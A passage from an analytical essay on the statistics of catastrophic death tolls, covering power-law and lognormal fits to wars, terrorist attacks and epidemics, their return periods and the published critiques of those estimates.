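| Deliberate attacks on civilians | about 76,500 |

The war between Russia and Ukraine caused at least 94,700 deaths, and massacres in Sudan accounted for most of the civilians killed in deliberate attacks. PRIO misleadingly describes the whole total as "battle-related", although nearly a third of the victims were civilians killed deliberately by armed groups or governments. According to DW, only 1994 and 2021 have been deadlier since the end of the Cold War. Rustad adds that conflicts involving states caused more battle deaths in the past five years than in the previous twenty, and that the escalation in the Middle East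 continued in 2026 with the war between the United States and Iran.

These figures are hard to reconcile with Pinker's new peace, at least as a description of the present. They are much weaker evidence about very large wars, because a year like 2025 could easily occur whether or not the risk of another world war has fallen since 1945. The Second World War killed an average of about 2.8 million people a year in battle, 18 times as many as all the conflicts involving states in 2025.

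The war in Ukraine counts as a large war by Clauset's definition. But the expected number of large interstate wars in the 22 years from 2004 to 2025 is 1.7 at the rate since 1940 and 2.9 at the average rate since 1823, so a couple of large wars would be unremarkable at either rate.

The rise in conflicts between states is more worrying, because the largest wars have been between states. If twice as many begin and each is as likely as before to escalate, the risk of an enormous war doubles. It is too early to assume this has happened, because the eight conflicts were not independent (Israel was a party to three) and some were brief border clashes, such as the one between Thailand and Cambodia.

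### Which event rate a forecaster should use

For conventional wars of all sizes, forecasters should use the recent rate, about 0.8 a year in Project Mars, because the evidence of a decline is strong. For the largest wars, the choice of historical period depends on which position in the dispute the forecaster accepts. The table scales Clauset's 161-year return period by the rate of large wars in each period, assuming that the same share of large wars reaches the size of the Second World War in every period.

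| Period | Large wars | Average gap | Return period of a war as large as the Second World War | Chance of at least one per century |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1823–2003 | 24 | 7.5 years | 161 years | 46% |
| 1823–1913 | 9 | 10.1 years | 216 years | 37% |
| 1914–1939 | 10 | 2.7 years | 58 years | 82% |
| 1940–2003 | 5 | 12.8 years | 273 years | 31% |

The estimate is 46% if nothing has changed and the whole record applies, which is close to Clauset's own 43%. It falls to 31% if the long peace is accepted in full. This difference is smaller than the intensity of the debate suggests, and smaller than the range of 23% to 55% produced by moving α one standard error in either direction. Weighting the two positions equally gives 38%.

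Excluding 1914–1939 as an anomaly would give a rate close to the one since 1940, but it would also remove both world wars, the kind of event a forecaster of catastrophe wants to predict.

All four rows would be badly wrong if the severity distribution had changed. Spagat and van Weezel point out that the record since 1945 is just as compatible with wars above 5 million battle deaths having become extremely rare. In that case, the chance of another war on the scale of the Second World War is far below 31%. We can't tell from the death tolls whether this has happened, so we have to rely on arguments about causes, the most important of which is nuclear weapons.

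### Nuclear weapons

Leaders' fear of nuclear weapons could make wars between great powers rarer, but the weapons could also make any such war much deadlier. If they multiply the rate of wars by r and the size of every war by k, then with a power-law tail of exponent α, the rate of wars above any given large size is multiplied by r·k^α. If α is 0.53 and wars become ten times deadlier, k^α is 3.4, so deterrence has to prevent about 70% of wars to keep the rate of such large wars unchanged. If wars become a hundred times deadlier, it has to prevent about 91%.

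Nobody can estimate r or k from the record. Eighty years without a nuclear war between great powers is compatible, at the 95% level, with a true rate as high as one every 27 years. The historical evidence is mixed. Spagat and colleagues cite research showing that the Korean War came very close to nuclear use, and that American policymakers became more willing to coexist with the Soviet Union and China during and after it.

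Pinker doubts that nuclear weapons did much to cause the long peace, partly because conventional war between great powers was already ruinous and partly because countries without nuclear weapons have repeatedly defied countries that have them. If the weapons prevented few wars, then r is close to 1, and their main effect is to make the worst wars deadlier.

The rate of wars since 1945 already reflects any effect of nuclear deterrence, so a forecaster who uses it should not lower it further to account for that effect. But the recorded death tolls come almost entirely from wars fought without nuclear weapons, so a forecast based on them leaves out most of the destruction that nuclear weapons could add.

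## How deadly terrorist attacks and other mass killings become

Terrorist attacks are far more common than wars, so researchers can estimate the tail of the distribution of their death tolls from hundreds of events instead of dozens. The fitted tail is lighter than the tail for wars, but heavy enough that the attacks of 11 September 2001 were less surprising than they seemed at the time.

### Attacks since 1968

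In *On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events*, Clauset, Young and Gleditsch (2007) used a database of 28,445 attacks worldwide between 1968 and mid-2006, of which 9,101 killed at least one person. The average toll was 4.35 deaths, and the largest was 2,749, in New York on 11 September 2001. A power law with an α of 1.38 (standard error 0.06) fitted the 547 attacks with at least 12 deaths well. (Papers on terrorism usually print α + 1, so all the exponents here are one lower than theirs.) With this α, the probability that an attack kills at least a given number of people falls to about 1/24 of its previous value when that number is multiplied by ten, compared with 1/3 in Clauset's fit to interstate wars.

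The tail varies with the weapon and the country. The table counts injuries as well as deaths.

| Attacks | Number | Largest toll | Threshold | α | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD countries (mostly rich) | 1,244 | 5,012 | 13 | 1.02 | 0.09 |
| Other countries | 9,634 | 5,213 | 47 | 1.51 | 0.07 |
| Explosives | 4,869 | 5,213 | 49 | 1.52 | 0.07 |
| Firearms | 4,603 | 1,058 | 5 | 1.37 | 0.05 |
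| Knives | 254 | 107 | 3 | 1.6 | 0.2 |
| Fire | 133 | 1,200 | 2 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Chemical or biological | 19 | 5,012 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

Attacks were rarer in OECD countries than elsewhere but had a heavier tail. Technology may be one reason. Politics probably matters too, since eight countries, led by Turkey, France and Spain, accounted for 84% of the OECD attacks. The population of the target city explained very little about how deadly attacks were.

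Clauset and colleagues conclude that the largest attacks are not statistically distinct from the rest. The gap between the largest attack and the others is a reasonable test of this. The September 11 attack in New York killed 5.5 times as many people as the next deadliest attack up to 2007, a set of truck bombings in Sinjar, Iraq, that killed about 500. Under a power law, the chance that the largest event is at least r times the second largest is r^−α, which is 9% here. That is unusual but not extraordinary. This result doesn't show that large and small attacks have the same causes, since different kinds of attack can together produce one smooth curve.

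Political scientists had mostly tried to predict how many attacks a country would suffer. One such model uses income, political institutions and past attacks. Clauset and colleagues adapted it to predict deaths per attack, and its highest prediction was below 10.

### How likely was 11 September?

Clauset and Woodard extended the data to the end of 2007. With a threshold of 10 deaths, the tail contains 994 attacks and α is 1.4. The chance that one of these attacks kills at least 2,749 people is

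(2,749/10)^−1.4 = 0.000385,

or about 1 in 2,600. The expected number over the 40 years is 994 × 0.000385 = 0.38, and the chance of at least one is 1 − exp(−0.38) = 32%.

This is close to the 30% they got by averaging over resampled records. Their estimates ranged from 11% to 35%, depending on the curve and threshold they used, and even 11% is too high to call the attack a statistical outlier.

A 2009 report for the US Department of Defense estimated 23% by fitting one power law to deadly attacks of every size. Clauset and Woodard repeated the calculation with more accurate inputs and got 18%, but they point out that the curve doesn't fit. It implies that 4% of deadly attacks kill 10 or more people, but the actual share is 7.5%.

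They also tried other data and ways of dividing them:

| Data | Chance of at least one attack as deadly | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All attacks, varying threshold | 35% | 18–67% |
| Global Terrorism Database, 1970–2007 | 53% | 12–85% |
| Mainly international attacks | 48% | 31–61% |
| OECD countries, varying threshold | 3% | 1–5% |
| OECD countries, threshold of 10 | 23% | 4–50% |
| Each type of weapon fitted separately | 56% | 34–84% |

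International attacks are a subset of all attacks, so they can't be more likely to include a catastrophe than all attacks together. The intervals overlap, and no estimate is clearly wrong. But the estimates evidently depend on the choice of data more than you would expect from the headline range of 11% to 35%.

When each weapon type was fitted separately, the estimated chance of one attack killing that many people was 37% for explosives, 2% for chemical and biological weapons, and 0.9% for knives. The knife estimate is implausible, since the worst knife attack in the 2007 study killed or injured 107 people. It arises because a power law has no upper limit unless an analyst adds one.

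### The forecasts for 2012 to 2021

Clauset and Woodard then forecast the chance of another attack that deadly between 2012 and 2021. They considered three possible numbers of deadly attacks per year: 400 (about the level around the year 2000), 2,000 (the level in 2007) and a pessimistic 10,000.

| Deadly attacks a year | Power law | Stretched exponential | Lognormal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 12% | 7% | 4% |
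| 2,000 | 46% | 31% | 19% |
| 10,000 | 94% | 82% | 64% |

No attack in those ten years killed as many people. The deadliest was probably the massacre at Camp Speicher in Iraq in June 2014, when Islamic State killed well over a thousand captured recruits.

This outcome is weak evidence about which curve is right. At 2,000 attacks a year, the chance of a decade without such an attack was 54% under the power law and 81% under the lognormal, so the result favours the lognormal by only 1.5 to 1. At 10,000 attacks a year, it would favour the lognormal by about 6 to 1. The true number was probably above 2,000, because terrorism rose sharply during the wars in Iraq and Syria, but a more exact estimate is difficult because databases count attacks so differently. The Global Terrorism Database lists 38,255 deadly attacks for 1970 to 2007, nearly three times as many as the database behind these forecasts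 lists for 1968 to 2007.

### Objections to the estimate

The *Annals of Applied Statistics* printed the paper with several replies, all titled *Discussion of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"*. Most questioned the assumption that every attack is an independent draw from one unchanging severity distribution.

Gill (2013) objected that the 40 years cover several eras and many unrelated conflicts. Home-grown terrorism declined dramatically in Western Europe, while Chechen attacks became regular only after the Soviet Union collapsed. The database also includes acts that Gill would call war crimes. These are fair points about causes, but the distribution of severity changed less than one might expect. Deadly attacks rose from 180 in 1999 to 3,555 in 2006, mostly because of Iraq and Afghanistan, yet the share that killed at least 10 people stayed near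 8%. *Spatio-temporal extreme event modeling of terror insurgencies* (2021) finds similar, heavy-tailed casualty distributions in the countries with the most casualties.

Mohler (2013) raised a more serious problem. Bombings contribute most to the estimate, but the 40 to 50 deadliest depart noticeably from the fitted power law. When Mohler let the curve bend at 80 deaths, the estimated chance of a bombing as deadly as 11 September fell from 37% to about 4%. Mohler chose the bend by eye, and a likelihood test favoured it only weakly (p = 0.07). Still, the 43 bombings above the bend were enough to lower the estimate almost tenfold. Schoenberg (2013) suggested a related curve, the tapered Pareto, which follows a power law at first and then falls exponentially. It fits some earthquake records slightly better than a plain power law, and might make 11 September an outlier after all.

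Schoenberg also noted that deciding where one attack ends and another begins is subjective. The database lists 11 September as three attacks because it happened in three places. By the same rule, the Hamas attack on Israel in October 2023, which killed about 1,200 people, would count as many separate events.

Several critics pointed out that attacks cluster in time, but *Common Statistical Patterns in Urban Terrorism* (2019) finds that the timing of attacks within single cities is random and memoryless. Clustering makes little difference to a ten-year forecast. Mohler expected between 1,000 and 3,000 attacks with at least 10 deaths each from 2012 to 2021. If totals of 1,000 and 3,000 are equally likely, the power law gives a 50% chance of an attack as deadly as 11 September, compared with 54% for exactly 2,000 attacks.

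Clustering matters much more for a forecast of next month, or if severe attacks tend to follow each other. Ross and Markwick (2026), in *Bayesian Modelling of Nonstationary Extreme Values Using a Nonparametric Hawkes Process*, allow for both effects. In their model, the rate of extreme events at time t is

λ(t) = μ + Σ κh(t − tᵢ).

Here μ is a constant background rate, and each earlier event, at time tᵢ, temporarily raises the rate. Each event triggers κ others on average, and h describes how the increase is spread over time. Severity can also differ between clusters. Across four real datasets, including one on terrorism, this model predicted held-out events better than simpler versions did.

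The published intervals may also be too narrow. Cui, Rohe and Zhang (2013) tested the bootstrap on simulated data with a known true probability. In two of six set-ups, the 90% intervals contained it only 64% and 71% of the time.

White (2013) doubted that history is much of a guide to rare human acts. By 1864 nobody had assassinated a US president, so a forecaster would have expected no assassinations over the next 40 years, but there were three. A forecaster in 1902 who relied on those 40 years would have expected five in the 20th century, but there was only one.

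In their *Rejoinder* (2013), Clauset and Woodard replied that their method doesn't require attacks to be independent and could include correlations between them. They warned that flexible curves like Mohler's can overfit when few events remain above the threshold. They also gave the power law some priority because it was the only curve with a published explanation of how terrorism could produce it, an argument that depends on the explanation being sound.

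### Groups that merge and break up

In the best-known explanation, attackers form groups that merge and break up, and larger groups kill more people. Johnson, Spagat and colleagues (2005), in *From old wars to new wars and global terrorism*, proposed it for the conflicts in Colombia and Iraq. Clauset and Wiegel (2009), in *A generalized aggregation-disintegration model for the frequency of severe terrorist attacks*, worked out a more general version, which assumes the following:

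1. A large, constant number of people are inclined towards terrorism. Each belongs to a cell, which may have only one member.
2. Any two cells can merge. The chance is proportional to the product of their sizes, because each member of one cell could make contact with each member of the other.
3. Occasionally, a cell breaks up into single individuals.
4. Every cell is equally likely to attack, whatever its size.
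5. The number of deaths is proportional to the size of the cell.

Eventually, cells of each size form as fast as they disappear. Let fₖ be the share of people in cells of size k. Break-ups are rare enough to ignore in this balance, so for every k of at least 2,

fₖ = ½ Σ fᵢfⱼ,

where the sum covers all pairs of sizes with i + j = k. The left side counts cells lost when they merge with others, and the right side counts new cells formed from smaller ones. All the shares add up to 1, so adding the equations for every k from 2 upwards gives ½ on the right. Half of the people are therefore in cells of two or more, and the other half are alone. The equation then gives 1/8 of people in pairs, 1/16 in threes, and so on.

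The share of people in cells of k members falls as k^(−3/2) when k is large. Each cell has k members, so the number of cells falls as k^(−5/2). Deaths are proportional to cell size, so they follow the same curve, and α is 1.5.

The result depends on how cells merge, not on how they break up, so police who only break up cells would not change α. If the chance that two cells merge rises with the product of their sizes raised to the power a, α becomes a + 0.5.

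The predicted α of 1.5 is close to the 1.4 found for terrorism worldwide and to the average for insurgencies and other armed conflicts. In *Fundamental patterns and predictions of event size distributions in modern wars*, Spagat, Johnson and van Weezel (2018) fitted power laws to the sizes of single events in 273 conflicts between 1989 and 2016. The mean and median α were both 1.5, and the estimates for 60 terrorist groups clustered around the same value. When they used a third of the conflicts to predict the mix of event sizes in the others, the power law gave narrower ranges than a lognormal with little or no loss of accuracy. The predictions were weaker for the largest events, which matter most for estimating the risk of catastrophe.

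However, α varied widely around the average, with the middle 95% of conflicts falling between 0.6 and 3.0. A tenfold increase in deaths cuts the probability to a quarter when α is 0.6 and to a thousandth when it is 3.0. Later versions of the model allow any α from about 0.5 to 2.5, depending on whether large or small groups hold together better. This makes the model more realistic but much harder to refute.

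*Patterns in Conflict Dynamics in Yemen and Syria*, the most recent test, reports α values mostly between 1.5 and 2.5, within the model's range. But the power law fitted acceptably in only one of the nine periods studied, and in the other eight the approximate p-values were below 0.01. The paper attributes the poor fits to small and incomplete datasets. That may be right, but then the same data can't support the model either.

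There is little direct evidence about the groups. *A review of mechanistic and data-driven models of terrorism and radicalization* (2019) describes pro-ISIS groups on a Russian social network, whose sizes had an α of 1.33. This supports the idea that groups merge and break up, but online groups are not attack cells. Clauset and Wiegel admit that nobody has systematically tested their assumptions. The assumption that deaths are proportional to cell size seems especially doubtful because 19 hijackers killed nearly 3,000 people on 11 September 2001.

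Clauset, Young and Gleditsch had proposed a different mechanism, in which the potential toll of a plot grows exponentially as the attackers plan it, while the chance that it survives arrest, accident or loss of nerve falls exponentially. This is the random stopping time from the first section, and it gives an α near 1 when the two rates are similar. It explains why α differs between weapons and countries more easily than the other mechanism does. Both mechanisms produce power laws, so the death tolls alone aren't enough to tell which one is at work.

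### Massacres and mass shootings

The 273 conflicts include violence against civilians by governments and rebels, but Spagat and colleagues give no separate exponent for massacres. Some massacres also appear in terrorism data. The second-deadliest event in the Global Terrorism Database up to 2007 is the killing of 1,180 Tutsi refugees in Rwanda on one day in April 1994. The Rwandan genocide as a whole killed at least several hundred thousand people, so the distribution of death tolls from single massacres is a poor guide to how many people might die in a campaign of mass killing.

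Published fits for mass shootings by lone gunmen are scarce. The closest substitute is the α of 1.37 for terrorist attacks with firearms, but many of those attacks involved several people. Two of the deadliest shootings by one person, in Norway in 2011 and Las Vegas in 2017, killed 69 and 60 people. Ammunition, time and the arrival of police limit what one gunman can do, so extending the terrorism curve to lone shootings with thousands of deaths would be unwise.

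### A finite mean, unless the weapons change

With an α of 1.4, an attack ten times as deadly is about 25 times less likely. Each tenfold increase in deaths therefore adds less to the average toll than the one before, and the mean is finite. The mean for attacks with at least 10 deaths is 35, and attacks at least as deadly as 11 September contribute about 11% of it. With Clauset's α of 0.53 for wars, a war ten times as deadly is only 3.4 times less likely. Each tenfold increase then adds about three times as much to the average as the one before, and the mean is infinite.

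The estimate for terrorism is at least four standard errors above 1, but it combines very different kinds of attack. In a mixture, the kind with the heaviest tail eventually dominates, however rare it is. Clauset and Woodard estimated an α of only 0.93 for international attacks, but their fit includes every attack with at least one death. In *Scale Invariance in Global Terrorism*, Clauset and Young noticed that the frequency of the older, mainly international attacks seemed to fall off faster above about 87 deaths.

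A shift to chemical or biological weapons could matter far more. Under the 2007 fits, a bombing that harms anyone has about a 1 in 14,000 chance of killing or injuring at least 5,000 people, compared with roughly 1 in 100 for a chemical or biological attack. If such attacks became common, the old α of 1.4 would badly understate the risk.

The figure of 1 in 100 is very unreliable because it is based on only 19 attacks. The largest was the 1995 release of sarin on the Tokyo subway, with 5,012 recorded casualties, a number Clauset and colleagues consider too high. Fewer than 20 of the victims died. None of the 19 attacks shows what a contagious pathogen could do. Its toll would depend on how far the disease spread, so past epidemics would be a better guide than past terrorism.

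## How large epidemics become

A contagious disease can grow from one case to millions, so its death toll depends on how far it spreads before something stops it. On Cirillo and Taleb's list of 72 epidemics, the median toll is 76,000 and the mean is 4.9 million. The Black Death accounts for 39% of the deaths on the list, and the five largest epidemics account for 87%.

### The case against point forecasts

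Cirillo and Taleb estimate a ξ of 1.62 for the largest epidemics (an α of 0.62), which suggests an infinite mean but does not rule out a finite one. They conclude that governments should plan for extremes, as the Netherlands does when it builds dykes, rather than base policy on point forecasts or on the average outcome of an epidemic model.

*On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables* shows that with an α of 1.13, which is high for epidemics, it takes about 100 trillion observations to estimate the mean as reliably as with 30 observations from a normal distribution. The paper also rejects exceedance probabilities as a tool for managing risk, because a small error in a probability can mean an enormous error in deaths. That goes too far, because these probabilities can help decide how much protection to provide. The Dutch have traditionally set dyke heights by the return period of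 a storm surge, which expresses an exceedance probability, and a health ministry can choose the size of a vaccine stockpile in the same way.

### A lognormal fits the same epidemics

Corral fitted a power law and a lognormal to the same list. The power law passed his test only for the 43 epidemics with at least 33,000 deaths, with an α of 0.34. The lognormal, cut off below 1,000 deaths, fitted all 72 epidemics (p = 0.94).

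The table shows how many of the 72 epidemics should reach a given size under each published fit.

| Deaths | On the list | Power law (α = 0.34) | Generalized Pareto (α = 0.62) | Lognormal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million or more | 18 | 13 | 16 | 15 |
| 10 million or more | 6 | 6.0 | 4.8 | 4.9 |
| 100 million or more | 1 | 2.7 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| 1 billion or more | 0 | 1.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

All three distributions are close to the record up to 10 million deaths. Beyond that, the tail of the power law with an α of 0.34 looks too heavy. It predicts about one epidemic with a billion deaths, which is more than the world's population for most of the period. The other two distributions are hard to tell apart even at a billion deaths.

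Corral also found that the lognormal fits significantly better than a power law when the comparison includes epidemics with fewer than about 360,000 deaths, but not when it is limited to the 21 largest. The result for the largest epidemics doesn't show that the far tail is a power law, because data drawn from a lognormal can produce it too. When Corral simulated lists of 72 epidemics from the lognormal, the lognormal had no significant advantage for the largest 23 on average, and for anywhere from 3 to 68 in individual lists. The simulated lists also reproduced the patterns in the diagnostic plots that Cirillo and Taleb had used as evidence of a power law.

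COVID-19 makes little difference to these fits. Cirillo and Taleb finished their list in April 2020 and recorded 133,500 deaths from COVID-19. *Global health 2050* (Jamison, Summers and colleagues, 2024) put excess deaths at just over 26 million by May 2023. Using that figure, which is nearly 200 times higher, lowers the α of Corral's power law only from 0.34 to 0.33.

### What follows for the mean

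Corral asked what total death toll to expect from an epidemic that has already killed a million people. The average for such epidemics on the list is about 20 million. The lognormal gives an expected toll of 109 million, and a power law with an α below 1 gives an infinite one.

The lognormal's mean is finite but not much more useful. With Corral's parameters, more than half of it comes from epidemics that would kill over 8 billion people. Either curve needs an upper limit on deaths before its mean makes sense, and the mean then depends on the limit chosen. Cirillo and Taleb use world population.

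Corral (2024), in *Moments of undersampled distributions*, concludes that trying to calculate the mean is pointless, because 72 epidemics contain almost no information about the part of the tail that determines it. He puts the chance that such a list includes at least one epidemic with a billion deaths at about 1%. That is too low, because he starts the power law at 1,000 deaths, which would produce only one epidemic with a million deaths instead of 18. The generalized Pareto and lognormal fits in the table give a chance of roughly 20%. His conclusion still holds, because one such event would not identify the curve.

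### What data could separate the curves

Waiting for more giant epidemics would take centuries, but historians could find more of the smaller ones. Corral names ten years between 1283 and 1800 in which Spain had epidemics that killed more than 10,000 people but are missing from the list.

Those gaps could explain one of his main signs of a lognormal, the rise in α with the threshold, because omitting small epidemics lowers α most at low thresholds. On the existing list, α is about 0.30 above 10,000 deaths and 0.34 above 33,000. If ten missing Spanish epidemics each killed 20,000 people, adding them would raise the first figure to 0.34 and leave the second unchanged, so the rise between those thresholds would disappear. The rise at higher thresholds would remain, but this calculation adds missing epidemics from only one country.

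Corral also wants to know how each epidemic's deaths accumulated over time and where they occurred. Data on location would show how tolls grow with the size of the affected area, and therefore where the tail should begin to bend. Such records probably do not exist for most epidemics before the 19th century.

### Why outbreaks have heavy tails

Suppose each infected person infects R others on average. If R is below 1, the outbreak dies out, and large outbreaks are exponentially rare. If R is above 1, the outbreak either dies out early by chance or keeps growing until conditions change.

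Outbreak sizes follow a power law when R is exactly 1. The chance that an outbreak lasts at least t rounds of infection is then proportional to 1/t. An outbreak that lasts that long typically has about t cases per round, or t² in total. To reach x cases, it must last about √x rounds, so the chance of reaching x is proportional to 1/√x. The α is therefore 0.5, and deaths have the same α if a fixed share of cases die.

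R has to be very close to 1 for this to explain large epidemics. If the number of people each case infects follows a Poisson distribution, the power law gives way to an exponential decline at around 200 cases when R is 0.9, and at around 20,000 when R is 0.99.

Corral suggests that human behaviour keeps R near 1, because people and governments respond when an epidemic grows large, and R falls from well above 1 to slightly below it. This would make an α of about 0.5 plausible, but he calls the model highly idealised. Superspreading, in which a few people infect many others, can raise α, which makes the tail lighter.

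Differences between diseases can also produce a power law. *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables* shows that if growth rates are exponentially distributed across epidemics, their sizes after a given time follow a power law. The mathematics is the same as for the random stopping time in the first section, except that here the growth rate varies and the time is fixed.

### What cuts the tail off

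An epidemic slows as it runs out of people to infect. In the simplest model, where everyone mixes with everyone else and nobody changes their behaviour, the share of people who are eventually infected, z, satisfies

1 − z = exp(−R₀z),

where R₀ is the average number of people that one case infects at the start. An R₀ of 2 gives 80%, and an R₀ of 3 gives 94%. In a world of 8 billion people, a disease that kills 1% of those infected would cause about 64 million deaths in the first case and 75 million in the second. Faster spread adds little at that point, but a disease ten times as lethal would kill ten times as many. The far end of the tail therefore depends mainly on how lethal a highly contagious pathogen can be. Nothing in the growth models above implies that lethality follows the same power law.

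Real epidemics usually stop much earlier. In Corral's spreading models, tolls also grow more slowly than population, so world population is a poor guide to the maximum toll.

Changes in behaviour can stop even a very lethal disease. SARS killed about 10% of known patients in 2003, but health authorities contained it within six months without a vaccine, mainly by finding and isolating cases. It killed fewer than 1,000 people, so it is not among the 72 epidemics.

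Several COVID-19 vaccines were ready in under a year, but Jamison and colleagues warn that without containment, most deaths in the next pandemic might come in the first three to six months, before vaccines arrive.

Deaths can also continue after the main waves. *An extended period of elevated influenza mortality risk follows the main waves* models annual influenza deaths using a power law with an upper limit and a tail that gradually lightens after each pandemic. An epidemic's toll therefore depends partly on when researchers decide it ended.

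### An event rate that changes over time

Marani, Katul and colleagues (2021), in *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*, used a longer list and dropped the assumption of a constant event rate. They found 395 epidemics between 1600 and 1945. Deaths and duration are known for 182, another 108 killed fewer than 10,000 people, and the remaining 105 have no recorded toll. They left epidemics after 1945 out of the severity fit because vaccines and effective treatments ended some of them.

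Marani and colleagues measured each epidemic's intensity instead of its total deaths. Intensity is deaths divided by duration in years and by world population. This measure avoids the problem of an upper limit on deaths, but it ranks a short epidemic above a long one with the same toll. A generalized Pareto distribution fitted the intensities over almost four orders of magnitude, with a ξ of 1.40 (α of 0.71). Changing every intensity at random by up to 50% made little difference.

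The number of epidemics per year varied ninefold and reached 12 in one year. To allow for this, the team divided the record into 20-year periods. If F(i) is the chance that a single epidemic stays below intensity i, the chance that all n epidemics in a year stay below it is F(i)ⁿ. For each period, the annual chance of at least one epidemic of intensity i or more is

1 − (1/20) Σ F(i)^nⱼ,

where nⱼ is the number of epidemics in year j.

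An epidemic as intense as the 1918 influenza would occur on average once every 91 years at the rate of epidemics around 1918, but once every 400 years at the 2000–2019 rate. A conventional model that assumes a constant rate gives an average of once every 235 years. The table uses the 2000–2019 rate.

| Event | Deaths per 1,000 people per year | Return period | Chance of at least one in 100 years |
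|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 at its recorded death rate | 0.33 | 59 years | 82% |
| Eight times as intense | 2.63 | 209 years | 38% |
| The 1918 influenza | 5.7 | 400 years | 22% |

The paper's best-known result is a 38% chance of experiencing a pandemic similar to COVID-19 in a 100-year lifetime. That figure is for the event in the second row, for which Marani and colleagues multiplied COVID-19's recorded death rate by eight. They did this because modelling suggested that some countries would have had up to eight times as many deaths without restrictions. Applying the highest multiplier to the whole world is a strong assumption. For a pandemic with COVID-19's recorded death rate, the lifetime chance is 82%.

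All these figures combine a recent event rate with a severity distribution from before 1945. These figures overstate the risk if modern medicine makes epidemics less deadly, and understate it if the rate rises. Marani and colleagues cite evidence that new diseases emerged increasingly often between 1940 and 2000, and calculate that tripling the current rate would cut the return period of a 1918-like epidemic to 127 years. Grilo (2024), in *Can a pandemic cause human extinction?*, finds a downward trend in annual epidemic deaths as a share of world population. Both could be right, because outbreaks can become more common while fewer of them grow large. Better surveillance also makes small outbreaks look more common than they used to.

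### Simulated pandemics

Insurers estimate losses from hurricanes and earthquakes with catastrophe models, which simulate many possible events. In *Estimated Future Mortality from Pathogens of Epidemic and Pandemic Potential*, Madhav, Oppenheim and colleagues used this method to estimate deaths from epidemics. They argue that the historical record is too short and incomplete for a fitted curve to be reliable.

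The simulation works in four steps:

1. Draw the properties of an outbreak at random, including where it starts, how easily the disease spreads and how lethal it is.
2. Simulate its spread around the world, using data on population and travel.
3. Add the response, such as vaccines and social distancing, which depends partly on how well prepared each country is.
4. Count the deaths until transmission stops.

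Madhav and colleagues simulated 100,000 versions of the coming year, which together contained millions of outbreaks. Half of the respiratory outbreaks killed about 120 people on average. The 1.4% that killed more than 50 million accounted for 68% of all deaths.

| Return period | Deaths from a respiratory pandemic of at least this size |
|---|---|
| 20 years | 5.6 million |
| 50 years | 35 million |
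| 100 years | 68 million |
| 200 years | 110 million |
| 1,000 years | 220 million |

These numbers don't follow a single power law. Between the 20-year and 100-year events, α is about 0.62, close to Cirillo and Taleb's estimate. Between the 100-year and 1,000-year events, it is about 2. If α had stayed at 0.62, the 1,000-year event would have killed 2.8 billion people. A bend like this is expected in a model where diseases run out of people to infect and governments respond.

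For events within historical experience, the simulations and Marani's curve give similar results. A pandemic as intense and as long as the 1918 influenza would kill about 130 million people today. The simulations put its return period between 200 and 333 years, compared with 400 on Marani's curve. For a pandemic with as many deaths as COVID-19, the simulations give 33 to 50 years and the curve gives 59.

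The published confidence intervals reflect only which simulated years were sampled, so they make the simulations look more precise than they are. Madhav and colleagues acknowledge much larger uncertainty about the model itself. In an extreme pandemic, for example, governments might respond far more forcefully than the model assumes, or society might collapse. Outsiders cannot check how much this uncertainty affects the results because the code is proprietary.

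### Expected deaths per year

The simulations give an average of 2.5 million deaths a year from respiratory pandemics, 1.6 million from influenza and 0.9 million from coronaviruses. Ebola and similar viruses add 26,000. *Pandemic risk* had earlier estimated 720,000 deaths a year from influenza, less than half the new influenza figure. Jamison and colleagues also use 2.5 million, but they took it from Madhav and colleagues, so it is not independent confirmation.

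The historical record offers a rough check on the simulated figure of 2.5 million deaths a year. The five main respiratory pandemics since 1900 killed about 88 million people, or 0.7 million a year, based on Cirillo and Taleb's tolls and a toll of 26 million for COVID-19. Scaling each toll to today's population raises the average to 1.8 million a year, 85% of it from the 1918 influenza. Estimates of that pandemic's toll range from 17 million to 100 million, so the scaled average could be anywhere from 0.7 million to 2.9 million a year. The simulated figure is towards the upper end of that range.

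The methods differ less on how much of the expected death toll comes from the largest epidemics. In Grilo's analysis of past epidemics, 94% comes from years in which epidemics kill at least 0.1% of the world's population. In the simulations, 97% comes from pandemics that kill more than 8 million people, also about 0.1% of the population.

### Engineered pathogens

None of these estimates has a category for engineered pathogens. The historical lists contain no pandemic known to have been started deliberately. Madhav and colleagues exclude bioterrorism and laboratory accidents, as well as bacteria, mosquito-borne diseases and unknown pathogens, and describe their results as a lower bound.

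The data may already include epidemics that were caused by accidents but counted as natural. Many virologists trace the 1977 influenza pandemic, which is not among the 72 epidemics, to a laboratory or a vaccine trial. The origin of COVID-19 is still disputed, and if it came from a laboratory, it should not count towards the rate of natural pandemics.

A catastrophe model could simulate the spread of an engineered pathogen once its properties were known, because the pathogen would still run out of people to infect and governments would still respond to it. But the model first draws those properties from distributions based on natural diseases. A designer could choose a combination of contagiousness and lethality that is rare or absent in nature, and an attacker could release the pathogen in many cities at once. A curve fitted to natural epidemics would be least reliable at the far end of the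 tail, because lethality largely determines that end.

The event rate is just as uncertain. As with nuclear war between great powers, after eighty years without a deliberate pandemic, the rate could still be anywhere from close to zero to 3.7% a year. The upper end is nearly as high as the 4.2% annual chance, estimated from the simulations, of a natural pandemic with at least 10 million deaths. Madhav and colleagues say that a model could include deliberate releases but would need information about the capabilities and strategies of terrorist groups, which a list of past epidemics does not contain.

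## Natural disasters and technological accidents

Physics limits how much energy one earthquake or storm can release, and engineers know how much fuel, water or radioactive material an industrial site holds. Forecasters can use this knowledge in place of part of the extrapolation from past events. For wars larger than any on record, they have little to go on except the curve fitted to past wars. However, knowing the possible size of a physical event is not enough to predict its death toll, which also depends on many other factors.

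### Earthquake energy

Small earthquakes outnumber large ones in a very regular way, known as the Gutenberg–Richter law:

log₁₀ N = a − bM.

N is the number of earthquakes in a region with magnitude M or more, a reflects how active the region is, and b is usually close to 1. Earthquakes of magnitude 7 or more are therefore about a tenth as common as those of magnitude 6 or more. Energy rises about 32-fold (10^1.5) with each unit of magnitude, so one earthquake of magnitude 9 radiates as much energy as a million of magnitude 5 (*Criticality and self-organization in branching processes*, 2012). In terms of energy, the law is a power law with α = b/1.5, or about 0.67.

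An α below 1 would make the mean energy infinite, but the movement of tectonic plates supplies only a finite amount of energy each year, so the curve has to bend downwards somewhere.

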